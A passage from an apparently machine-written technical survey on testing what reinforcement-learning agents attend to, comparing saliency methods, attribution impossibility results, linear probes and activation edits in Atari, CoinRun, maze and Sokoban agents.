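| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.74 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity was best for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage, but only when the covering was black. When it was random pixels, both did worse than a random map, which had the best advantage score of all in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

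The ranking depended largely on whether the test altered frames the same way the method did. Both methods had used black patches to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues switched Occlusion Sensitivity to grey patches, its Q-value score rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the test that used random pixels, but fell to about the level of a random map in the test that used black. Although they had tried 4,918 combinations of settings beforehand, no method did well in every version of the test.

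A better explanation for the difference between the two outputs is that the displayed score is a good guide to how well the game is going but not to where to move next. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. A measure of the advantage is therefore better than a measure of the Q-value for explaining why an agent chose an action.

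#### How altered frames distort the scores

A partly covered frame can show a better situation for the agent than the real one. In Ms. Pac-Man, covering the ghosts in black removes them from the frame. If a map ranks the dots first and the ghosts last, the early steps show a maze full of dots and no ghosts, and the Q-value may rise far above its original level. The map then gets a high insertion score even if the ghosts had the strongest influence on the agent. This may be why some Q-value scores are well above 1.

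Frames covered with random pixels have a different problem, since they resemble nothing the agent saw in training. Some agents gave them strongly negative values, which made some insertion scores negative.

Englebert and colleagues prefer to cover photographs with a blurred copy, to avoid adding sharp edges. They warn that the altered pictures still don't look natural, and that insertion and deletion scores should never replace looking at the maps. But the edge-detector comparison shows that people can't reliably judge a map by looking at it. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing the game state instead of the picture.

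### A network that can't see the bottom of the picture

One can test a saliency map without altering frames if one knows that part of the image can't affect the network's output. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that ignores part of the image and checked whether class activation maps highlighted that part.

They removed the last pooling layer of the VGG16 photograph classifier, so that its backbone ended in a grid of 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set all the weights for the lowest nine rows of cells to zero. The filters just above those rows still respond to part of the picture below them, so only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 rows of pixels (24%) could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for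 the same network without the zeros.

#### The theorem about Grad-CAM

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM makes this mistake in a simpler network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of cells, and one fully connected layer. The weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, and all the others are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ. If the network has V filters and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell (i, j) is at least

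((V − 20) / √V) · √(h′w′ / 16π) · (τ² / hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the feature maps, h′ × w′ is their size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch that the cell covers. The bound is positive for every patch that isn't completely black, including patches in the half of the image that can't affect the network's output.

The mistake arises because Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions. A filter that raises the class score in the upper half gets a positive weight for its whole channel, so Grad-CAM also highlights its responses in the lower half.

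The theorem covers only an untrained network that is much shallower than an Atari agent's. The experiment with the larger network tests whether the mistake remains after training.

#### The results for each method

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 pictures with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX, they joined pieces of two photographs. For STACK-GEN, they asked an image generator for pictures of one animal stacked on another. For each map Λ, they calculated

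μ = ‖Λ in the unseen part‖ / ‖Λ‖

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table gives the average of μ × 100, and the correct value is 0.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
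| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Eigen-CAM did worst on both sets. A map with the same brightness everywhere would score √(54/224) × 100, or 49.1, so Eigen-CAM put at least as much emphasis on the unseen part as such a map would.

We would expect this from Eigen-CAM's formula. The network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, so they respond to the lower animal much as they do to the upper one, and the first component probably includes both. The network was also fully trained, which undermines Muhammad and Yeasin's assumption that training keeps the relevant features and smooths out the others. Training may have made the filters useful for recognising animals, but it couldn't stop them from responding in places where the rest of the network didn't use their output.

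HiResCAM avoids these false highlights because the derivatives are zero in the lowest nine rows. But its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture has no effect on the network's output. The score μ doesn't penalise these missing highlights because it counts only false ones.

Ordinary networks have no such wall, and the pictures were designed to make the methods highlight the wrong animal. But the problem arises more naturally in games than in photographs, because the score display, the walls and the opponent's side are always in the same place, and the head of the classic Atari network has separate weights for every cell. The head can learn to give the cells at the top of the frame almost no weight, while the digits there still activate the same filters as the ball.

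### Eigen-CAM and Grad-CAM under different kinds of training

Eigen-CAM did better in a 2026 comparison by Arrighi and colleagues, who studied photograph classifiers trained with three objectives. Cross-entropy, the usual objective, rewards a high probability for the correct class. The supervised contrastive and triplet objectives instead train the backbone to give pictures of the same class similar features and pictures of different classes different ones. The researchers then trained a single layer to classify these features.

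The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a ResNet-50 on 50 ImageNet classes. Each version was trained five times.

They measured faithfulness with pixel flipping, a kind of deletion score, so lower is better. They measured continuity by adding faint noise to each picture and calculating the SSIM between the maps before and after, so higher is better.

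| Data and objective | Faithfulness, Grad-CAM | Faithfulness, Eigen-CAM | Continuity, Grad-CAM | Continuity, Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, cross-entropy | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR10, contrastive | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR10, triplet | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
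| ImageNet, triplet | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.45 |

Eigen-CAM's faithfulness was almost the same as Grad-CAM's on CIFAR10 and slightly worse on ImageNet. This agrees with Karmani and colleagues' blurring test and supports the idea that the strongest features of a photograph classifier are often useful ones. These networks pool their feature maps before the last layer, so that layer gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears. Most of the pictures also have one main subject. Both properties help Eigen-CAM, but Atari agents usually lack the pooling, and their screens usually lack a single main subject. The table doesn't include a random map for comparison.

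The training objective made a larger difference than the method, and contrastive training gave the best faithfulness scores throughout. Arrighi and colleagues warn that contrastive training may make networks respond more predictably to altered pictures, and so make the pixel-flipping score more reliable, without making the maps more faithful.

Eigen-CAM had the higher continuity in five of the six comparisons. High continuity is useful if one wants steady maps, but it isn't evidence of influence, since a map that never changed would score a perfect 1. Arrighi and colleagues also tested whether a picture's maps differed between classes, but had to leave out Eigen-CAM because it draws the same map for every class.

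### What attribution scores can't prove

Feature attribution methods give each input feature, such as a pixel, a score for its part in the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on such methods that have two properties.

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the average output for a baseline, such as a black frame.
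- A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

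People often use these scores to infer how changing a feature would change the output. Under two assumptions, the theorem shows when this inference can fail.

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
2. The set of possible networks is rich enough. For any behaviour within that range, it includes networks that behave that way there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere.

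Moderately large ReLU networks meet the second assumption. Now take any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, such as "the output doesn't change" and "the output rises", and any rule that decides between them from the attribution scores. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly identifies the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly identifies the second, each for the network on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

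For example, suppose the only input is the brightness of one pixel of the ball, which is 0.8, and the baseline is 0. Three networks all output 0 at the baseline and 1 when the brightness is 0.8. If the pixel gets slightly brighter, the first network's output rises, the second's stays the same and the third's falls. Completeness requires the pixel's score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in all three cases, so the score can't distinguish the networks.

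The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on three image datasets and tested whether the scores showed how changing a pixel would affect the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, and so did input gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. On tabular data with about ten features, the simpler methods sometimes did much better.

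Their alternative is to change the feature and run the network again, as often as necessary. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. To detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ, n runs give a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

without any false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features one changes together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels. This favours changing a few meaningful facts about a game, such as the height of the ball, over changing many pixels independently.

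#### Which methods and claims the theorem covers

Of the four claims about a highlighted ball, the theorem directly concerns only influence, and only for small changes to the current frame. It doesn't cover whether the ball activates a layer or whether a probe could read its position. It does matter indirectly for task knowledge, which includes using the information to act, so a score that can't establish influence can't establish task knowledge.

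The theorem doesn't cover input gradients, which are correct for small enough changes, or Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM, which aren't complete. HiResCAM is complete with respect to the activations if the head is a single layer without a constant term and the baseline is zero. The theorem doesn't apply in that case either, because such a head is too simple to meet the second assumption, and HiResCAM's scores are then correct.

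*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated, so an agent that follows the ball could play as well as one that follows the paddle. A faithful ranking would then have to differ between the two agents.

For Eigen-CAM, the inequality follows without the theorem. The map is computed from the backbone, so a head that uses the ball and one that ignores it can have the same map. If a rule based on that map returns "uses the ball" with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Like the theorem, this rules out a guarantee that the map shows what the head uses, but the map may still tend to do so in trained networks. The deletion scores suggest that it does in photograph classifiers,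 while the masked network shows that it can fail badly when the head treats different parts of the picture differently.

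## Reading and editing a network's internal activations

Probes test whether a network's activations encode something, such as the ball's position, but not whether the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers can edit the activations without changing the game, so any change in behaviour must come from the edit.

### Training a probe to find the ball

A linear probe for the ball's height computes

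ŷ = w · g + b

where g is the list of activations in one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers freeze the agent's network, run it on frames for which they know the true height, and fit w and b to these examples. They then score the probe on new frames. A common score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average height.

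In the Atari benchmark of Anand and colleagues, each probe instead predicts one of 256 possible values, because the console stores each fact in a single byte. A probe on a layer of 256 activations therefore needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights per fact. Anand and colleagues trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000 others. The benchmark covers six facts about Pong: the ball's two coordinates, the heights of the two paddles and the two scores.

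Across 22 games, probes on an untrained network did worst at locating small objects such as balls and missiles, with an average F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.58 for scores, clocks and other displays. Accurately reading a ball's position from a trained network is therefore better evidence of learning than accurately reading the game score.

Anand and colleagues also probed agents that had trained for 50 million frames with the algorithm PPO. The table gives F1 scores for some of the games.

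| Game | Always guessing the most common value | Untrained network | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Breakout | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Boxing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Seaquest | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Tennis | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

In 20 of the 22 games, the facts were harder to read from the trained agent than from one with random weights. Yet the Pong agent won by an average of 21 points, the largest possible margin.

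The agent's design may explain this. A single linear layer computes its action scores from the 256 activations, so by that point the network needs only the information that distinguishes one action from another. It might keep the fact that the ball is 12 pixels above the paddle but discard both heights, and no probe could then recover either height. The scoring is also strict, since a prediction one pixel off counts as wrong. A low score therefore isn't evidence that the agent never represented the ball, and the ball's position may be easier to find in an earlier layer. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

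*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports much better probe results for IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate games. Linear probes for the ball's position in Pong reached an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Keeping the exact position is more useful to a simulator than to a policy, because a simulator has to draw the ball in the right place.

### Why a successful probe may mislead

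A probe is a trained model, so it may learn to compute the answer instead of reading it from the network's activations. A large enough probe could locate the ball from raw pixels. Researchers can limit this by keeping the probe small and linear. They can also check for it by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network's activations and on the game's raw input, then comparing the results.

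A further problem in Pong is that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost perfectly correlated. A probe that read only the paddle could predict the ball's height with an R² of about 0.99, so an excellent score on ordinary frames wouldn't show that the network encodes the ball's height separately. Probing for the ball's horizontal position gives safer evidence, because the opponent's paddle moves only up and down.

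The probe also doesn't test whether the head uses the ball's height. Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 1). A probe with weights (2, −1) reads the height as 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and the head, with weights (1, 2), computes a score of 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. If the activations change to (5, 0), the probe's reading doubles to 10, but the head's score is still 5. The probe can therefore read the height perfectly even though the height has no effect on the action.

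*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes linear probes as evidence of association and ranks edits to activations one step higher, as evidence from intervention. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that used both on a network that predicts moves in a board game. Researchers used a probe to read the board from the activations, then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different piece on one square. The predicted moves changed in line with what would be legal on the altered board.

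### Blinding a CoinRun agent to hazards

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used a kind of saliency map to decide what to edit in an agent that played the game CoinRun. The agent had to avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies on the way to a coin. Its input at each step was one 64×64-pixel image, with two small squares in the corner that showed its speed.

They began with the activations a of the third convolutional layer and the value estimate F(a). Using Integrated Gradients, they calculated

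a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The baseline sets every activation in the layer to zero, so the attributions sum to F(a) − F(0), and each one is a share of the value estimate.

They then collected these shares from a few thousand frames and looked for a small number of patterns across the channels, much as Eigen-CAM does with the activations of one frame. They also tried activations, but found that the value shares usually gave more relevant patterns, because value shares also reflect whether a response matters to the output.

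They first tried to find out what each pattern detected using feature visualisation, which adjusts a picture of random noise until a chosen part of the network responds strongly, but this produced only clouds of colour. They then collected the patches of real frames that most strongly activated each pattern, which revealed detectors for buzzsaws, coins and enemies. The coin detector also responded to one of the speed squares when the agent was running right at full speed. A bright spot in the corner and one on a coin could therefore come from the same channels but mean unrelated things.

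Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretation by removing a detector. If v is its pattern of channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
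|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw detector removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy detector removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw detector made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and left other kinds of failure roughly unchanged. Random damage to the network should have increased every kind of failure, so this is good evidence that the network encoded buzzsaws in those channels and used them to avoid being hit. Removing the detector for left-moving enemies also made collisions with right-moving ones more common, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

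But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, compared with 12.76% after the edit. The network must have had other ways of detecting them. A small effect from an edit therefore doesn't show that an agent ignores an object, since the network may still detect the object by other means.

Hilton and colleagues edited only hazard features, and their maps of coins are harder to interpret. Coins usually raised the value estimate, but every level ends with a long wall as well as a coin. If seeing the end should raise the estimate by 2%, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would work equally well in training, but neither would show that the policy aims for the coin. Other CoinRun agents ran past the coin after researchers moved it.

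Such clear detectors may also depend on varied training. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, two researchers judged an average of 20% of the patterns interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The judgements varied widely, and Hilton and colleagues consider the idea highly unproven. If the idea is right, detectors may be harder to find in networks trained on Atari games, whose screens vary much less.

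### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

The CoinRun edits only removed something from the network's activations, while those in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) also added something. The network had trained in mazes where the cheese, its only reward, was always in the top right corner area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

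A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with 16 by 16 cells. Mini and colleagues looked at heatmaps of the individual channels and found 11 that were bright wherever the cheese was. They then tested these channels in two ways.

First, they replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels only record where the cheese is, this should affect the network's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the network's preferred action at the point where the routes parted in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

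A comparison over all the squares of 30 mazes gave weaker support. The table shows the average change in the action probabilities.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position changed. But most of their effect remained when the position stayed the same, so they probably carry other information too.

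In their second test, Mini and colleagues wrote in a false position. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to +5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to the target. Averaged over the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, it was 0.647 with the edit to one channel and 0.695 with a weaker edit to all 11. For a path of ten steps, that difference would raise the chance of walking straight to the target from 1.3% to 2.6%.

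Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so these channels are only part of how the network finds it. The edits also failed more often for targets far from the usual route to the corner. The network encodes the cheese's location and can use it to choose a route, but doesn't always do so. A heatmap of the cheese channels would be bright at the cheese even in mazes where the agent went to the corner.

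### Reading and changing a plan in Sokoban

Probes and edits are most convincing when researchers use the same directions for both. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent that plays Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in planning procedure. It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move.

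Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Both answers depend on what the agent will do later in the game, so a heatmap of the current board couldn't display them. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist, based on the Sokoban findings, that requires the activations to predict several steps ahead, not just the next action.

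The probes had only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. They did far better than probes trained on the raw board, which suggests that the network, not the probe, had worked out the plan. The probes' readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves before acting, the readings became more accurate during the wait, as expected if the agent was still improving its plan.

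For the edits, they built levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the agent take the long one. Their formula was

g′ = g + wₖ

where g is the list of activations at a square and wₖ is the probe's weights for answer k. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, over 200 levels of each kind.

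| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe weights | Agent's own route, random vectors | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's weights worked much better than the random vectors in every case, so the agent evidently uses the information the probes read. But random vectors also succeeded about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, which makes a success rate of 56% less impressive than it would seem without the control. Disturbing the squares on the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it.

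*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later described how such a plan could form, by partly working out the mechanism of a Sokoban network that stores future moves in particular channels. The network's filters extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network places negative values at obstacles, and these spread back along a path and erase its last steps so that another path can replace it. Adding "never" to a square may have a similar effect to putting an obstacle there.

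This is unusually direct evidence of task knowledge, but the agent received the board as a symbolic grid, so it didn't have to recognise objects in an image. An Atari agent does, and its layers may not match positions in the game as neatly as this agent's layers match the squares of the board.

### Activations that never occur in play

An edit can create activations that no real frame would produce. Mini and colleagues tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze, and were surprised that the network behaved sensibly at all, since it had never trained with such edits. If the agent goes to the target after an edit, the network can respond to the edited activations, but it may not rely on them in ordinary play.

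They also calculated how the activations differed with and without the cheese, then added or subtracted the difference. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it didn't make the agent more likely to. Someone who had tried only addition could have concluded that these activations didn't matter.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026), which studies a chess model, uses six types of intervention because earlier evidence shows that the choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. Copying activations from another real frame is safer than inventing a value, since each copied number has occurred before. But the combination of copied and original activations may still be new, as in the maze network, where 11 channels came from one maze and the other 117 came from a different one.

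An edit's effect also needs to be compared with the effects of other edits. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, pushing the activations of the IRIS simulator of Breakout along a probe's direction changed the simulator's predictions, and the size of the change correlated with the size of the push at 0.96 or higher. But a larger push in almost any direction would probably cause a larger change. The evidence would be more convincing if pushing along the direction for the ball's position moved the predicted ball by the right amount and left the paddle where it was.

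Separating objects in this way is difficult when one channel responds to several things. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list in which almost every number is zero. Ideally, each number stands for one quantity, such as what the robot's gripper is doing. To test whether the policy uses that quantity, researchers fix the number at a large value while the policy runs. The autoencoder makes it clearer what they are changing, but the large value may again never occur in practice.

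### From a heatmap of the Pong ball to a test

If an Eigen-CAM map of a Pong agent highlights the ball, one hypothesis is that the network represents the ball's height and uses it to place the paddle. The main alternative is that the agent follows the opponent's paddle instead.

1. **Probe for both heights.** Ordinary frames can't separate the ball from the opponent's paddle, so the researchers should train and test the probes on frames from a modified game in which the opponent often stops. They should run the same probes on raw frames and on an untrained network. If the trained network gives clearly better predictions of the ball's height, it encodes the ball in a form that the picture alone doesn't provide.
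2. **Edit one height at a time.** The researchers change the activations so that the probe reads the ball as 10 pixels higher, while the reading for the opponent's paddle stays the same. They check whether the agent moves its own paddle up, then do the reverse with the opponent's paddle. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.
3. **Change the game.** They stop the opponent's paddle while the ball travels towards the agent, and see which of the two the agent follows.

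The edit in the second step can change more than the intended reading. For example, if the ball probe has weights (1, 1) and the opponent probe has weights (0, 1), adding (5, 5) to the activations raises the ball reading by 10 and the opponent reading by 5, so either change could cause the network's response. Adding (10, 0) instead raises the ball reading by the same amount without changing the opponent reading.

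| Test | Agent that uses the ball | Agent that uses the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | May highlight the ball | May highlight the ball |
| Probe for the ball's height | Should succeed | May succeed |
| Raise the ball reading | Moves its paddle up | Doesn't respond |
| Raise the opponent reading | Doesn't respond | Moves its paddle up |
| Stop the opponent | Still returns the ball | Misses the ball |

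The probe and the edit would help explain why most Pong agents play much worse when the opponent stops. If the probe finds the ball but the edit has no effect, the backbone may be adequate, but the head may not be using all of its output. Training a new head against varied opponents might then be enough. If no layer encodes the ball's height better than an untrained network, the backbone probably needs further training too.
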